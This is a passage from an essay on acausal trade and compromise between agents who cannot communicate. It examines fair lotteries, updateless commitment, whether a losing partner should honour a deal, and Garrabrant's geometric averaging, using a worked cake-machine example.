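Acausal partners who want to hold a lottery have no shared coin, so each has to randomize independently. In Oesterheld's version of another game by Hofstadter, twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly five do, each of those five wins a billion dollars. With a shared draw, they could select five senders and give everyone a 25 per cent chance of winning. Without one, the best they can do if they all follow the same rule is to send the telegram with probability ¼ each. Exactly five people then send it only about 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Everyone still has an equal chance of winning, but that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

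It is also unclear whose probabilities determine the chances. Treutlein assumes that all partners start with the same probabilities and then update on their own situation, and he leaves relaxing this assumption to later work. Even so, each partner's expected gain depends on what that partner believes after updating. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and everyone who compromises adds 3 units to the other kind's goal and takes 1 unit from their own kind's. If A thinks that half of the other agents are B's kind, A expects a gain of 1.5 from them and a loss of 0.5 from agents of A's own kind. If B thinks that only a fifth of the others are A's kind, B expects a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.8, and so has no reason to join. A may therefore believe that the deal gave B a good chance when B would have disagreed.

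Partners with different starting probabilities might still all expect to gain, but their agreement could be spurious in Mongin's sense. They might also prefer weights that shift, as in Critch's machine, where a partner can lose influence just because it predicted badly.

To judge whether chances are fair, we also need a moment from which to measure them. In the cake machine case we can use the first day, when both agents exist and neither knows the flavour. Partners in separate parts of the universe may share no such moment. They may learn different things in different orders, and one may know from the start that its world favours the other. We could measure chances from what they would believe if they ignored everything they had learned, but the result would depend on what we chose to have them ignore. Epstein and Segal met the same difficulty with the lottery of birth. Myerson's theorems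 imply that partners who are not utilitarians may choose differently depending on whether they plan ahead or wait.

Acausal partners know one another only by description, so Mahtani's problem affects them directly. Under the names "agent 1" and "agent 2", both agents expect 2.2 from the policy that gives all the cake to whoever prefers the flavour. Under the descriptions "the one who prefers the machine's flavour" and "the one who doesn't", the first expects 4.4 and the second expects nothing. Without a deal they would get 2 and 1, so under these descriptions the policy is better only for the first. The names seem more natural, because each agent knows her own tastes but not what the machine makes. But Treutlein's model treats all partners of the same type alike, and a type includes an agent's circumstances as well as its values. If we group partners by values alone, a group may expect to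 do very well while some of its members are in places where the policy always goes against them.

### Whether the loser may refuse to pay

When agent 1 learns that the machine makes vanilla, she can still press the button that sends the cake to herself. Keeping to the first-day policy leaves her with nothing. On the *updateless* view, she should keep to it anyway, because an updateless agent follows the policy that was best given what she believed before she learned her situation. On the first day, the policy was worth 2.2 to her, compared with 1.8 for an exchange and 1.5 for no deal. If she would refuse when she loses, then agent 2, who reasons the same way, would have refused if the machine had made strawberry.

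This is how Machina's mother reasons, except that agent 1 has to impose the loss on herself. Oesterheld asks losers to keep their side of the compromise. He also says that information likely to shift the weights is potentially harmful, and that it would be important to persuade people to become updateless before they come across it. He doubts that this will matter often, since people would need reliable knowledge about much of the universe to know that a compromise had turned out badly overall. Treutlein avoids the problem by assuming that the partners can commit to the deal and that new information about their situation will not change it.

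Armstrong's criticism does not help agent 1. He agrees that reasonable agents adopt the policy of paying when they can adopt it in advance, and she had a whole day to do so. His objection applies to an agent who first thinks about the machine after learning that it makes vanilla, because there was never a time when agreeing would have been profitable for her.

One reply is that her way of reasoning existed before she did. Other agents may have used it before they knew their situation, and the commitment belongs to the reasoning more than to any one agent. This may explain why agents who reason this way do well on average. But if an agent cares only about what she herself gets and already knows that she has lost, it gives her no self-interested reason to keep the commitment.

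Fairness might provide a better reason. If agent 1 would have accepted the extra strawberry cake from agent 2, she has some obligation to accept a loss when the luck goes the other way. This holds even if she never formally agreed to anything, because it depends on what each would have done for the other. The argument is much weaker if agent 2 would not have accepted a loss for her, or if she would have refused the benefit. It also doesn't support the waiting souls' claim that A owes something to a B who never exists, unless we can make sense of the idea that B would have accepted a loss for A if B had existed instead.

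A policy may be unfair even where the loser should keep her side of the bargain. An updateless agent will keep a bargain that gave her only a one in a million chance of winning, if the prize was large enough. Updateless reasoning requires her to keep to the policy that was best beforehand, but we need another criterion to judge whether the partners should have chosen a more equal one.

### Multiplying instead of adding

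Scott Garrabrant's *geometric rationality*, proposed in 2022, builds more concern for equality into the compromise by replacing some ordinary averages with geometric ones. For two partners with equal weight, we multiply their expected utilities and take the square root. This ranks prospects the same way as Nash's product if each partner would get zero utility without a deal. Garrabrant accepts that the result violates independence, partly because he thinks fairness can make a coin toss between two equally good options better than either.

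For the four policies, the geometric average is 0 if everything goes to A, 0.5 for one world each or half each, and 0.45 for the wasteful division. Maximizing it therefore never gives everything to one partner when both could get something. The difference from a weighted sum is clearest when the weights are unequal. Suppose that A's weight is ⅔ and B's is ⅓, perhaps because A was twice as likely to exist. Maximizing a weighted sum gives A the whole unit. A weighted geometric average raises each partner's expected utility to the power of that partner's weight and multiplies the results. It is highest when A gets two thirds of the unit and B gets one third, so each partner's share equals its weight.

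But the geometric average gives no guidance if one partner cannot gain under any policy, because the product is then always zero. Treutlein's model avoids this by leaving out partners who have nothing to gain from the deal. Like other ex ante criteria, the geometric average doesn't penalize a policy for leaving a partner with nothing by bad luck, since it ranks giving each partner one whole world as high as giving each half of both worlds.

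Using the geometric average also makes the updateless commitment more important. On the first day, the geometric average for the cake machine is 2.2 if all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour and 1.8 if the agents exchange. Once they know that the machine makes vanilla, the average is √(0 × 4.4) = 0 under the first policy and √(1.2 × 2.4), about 1.70, if they exchange. Agents who maximise the geometric average again on the second day will therefore exchange, and each loses 0.4 of the 2.2 she could have expected. They can avoid this loss by committing on the first day. An agent who comes into existence on the second day, already knowing the flavour, cannot make that commitment, and Armstrong would say that she has no reason to act as if she had.
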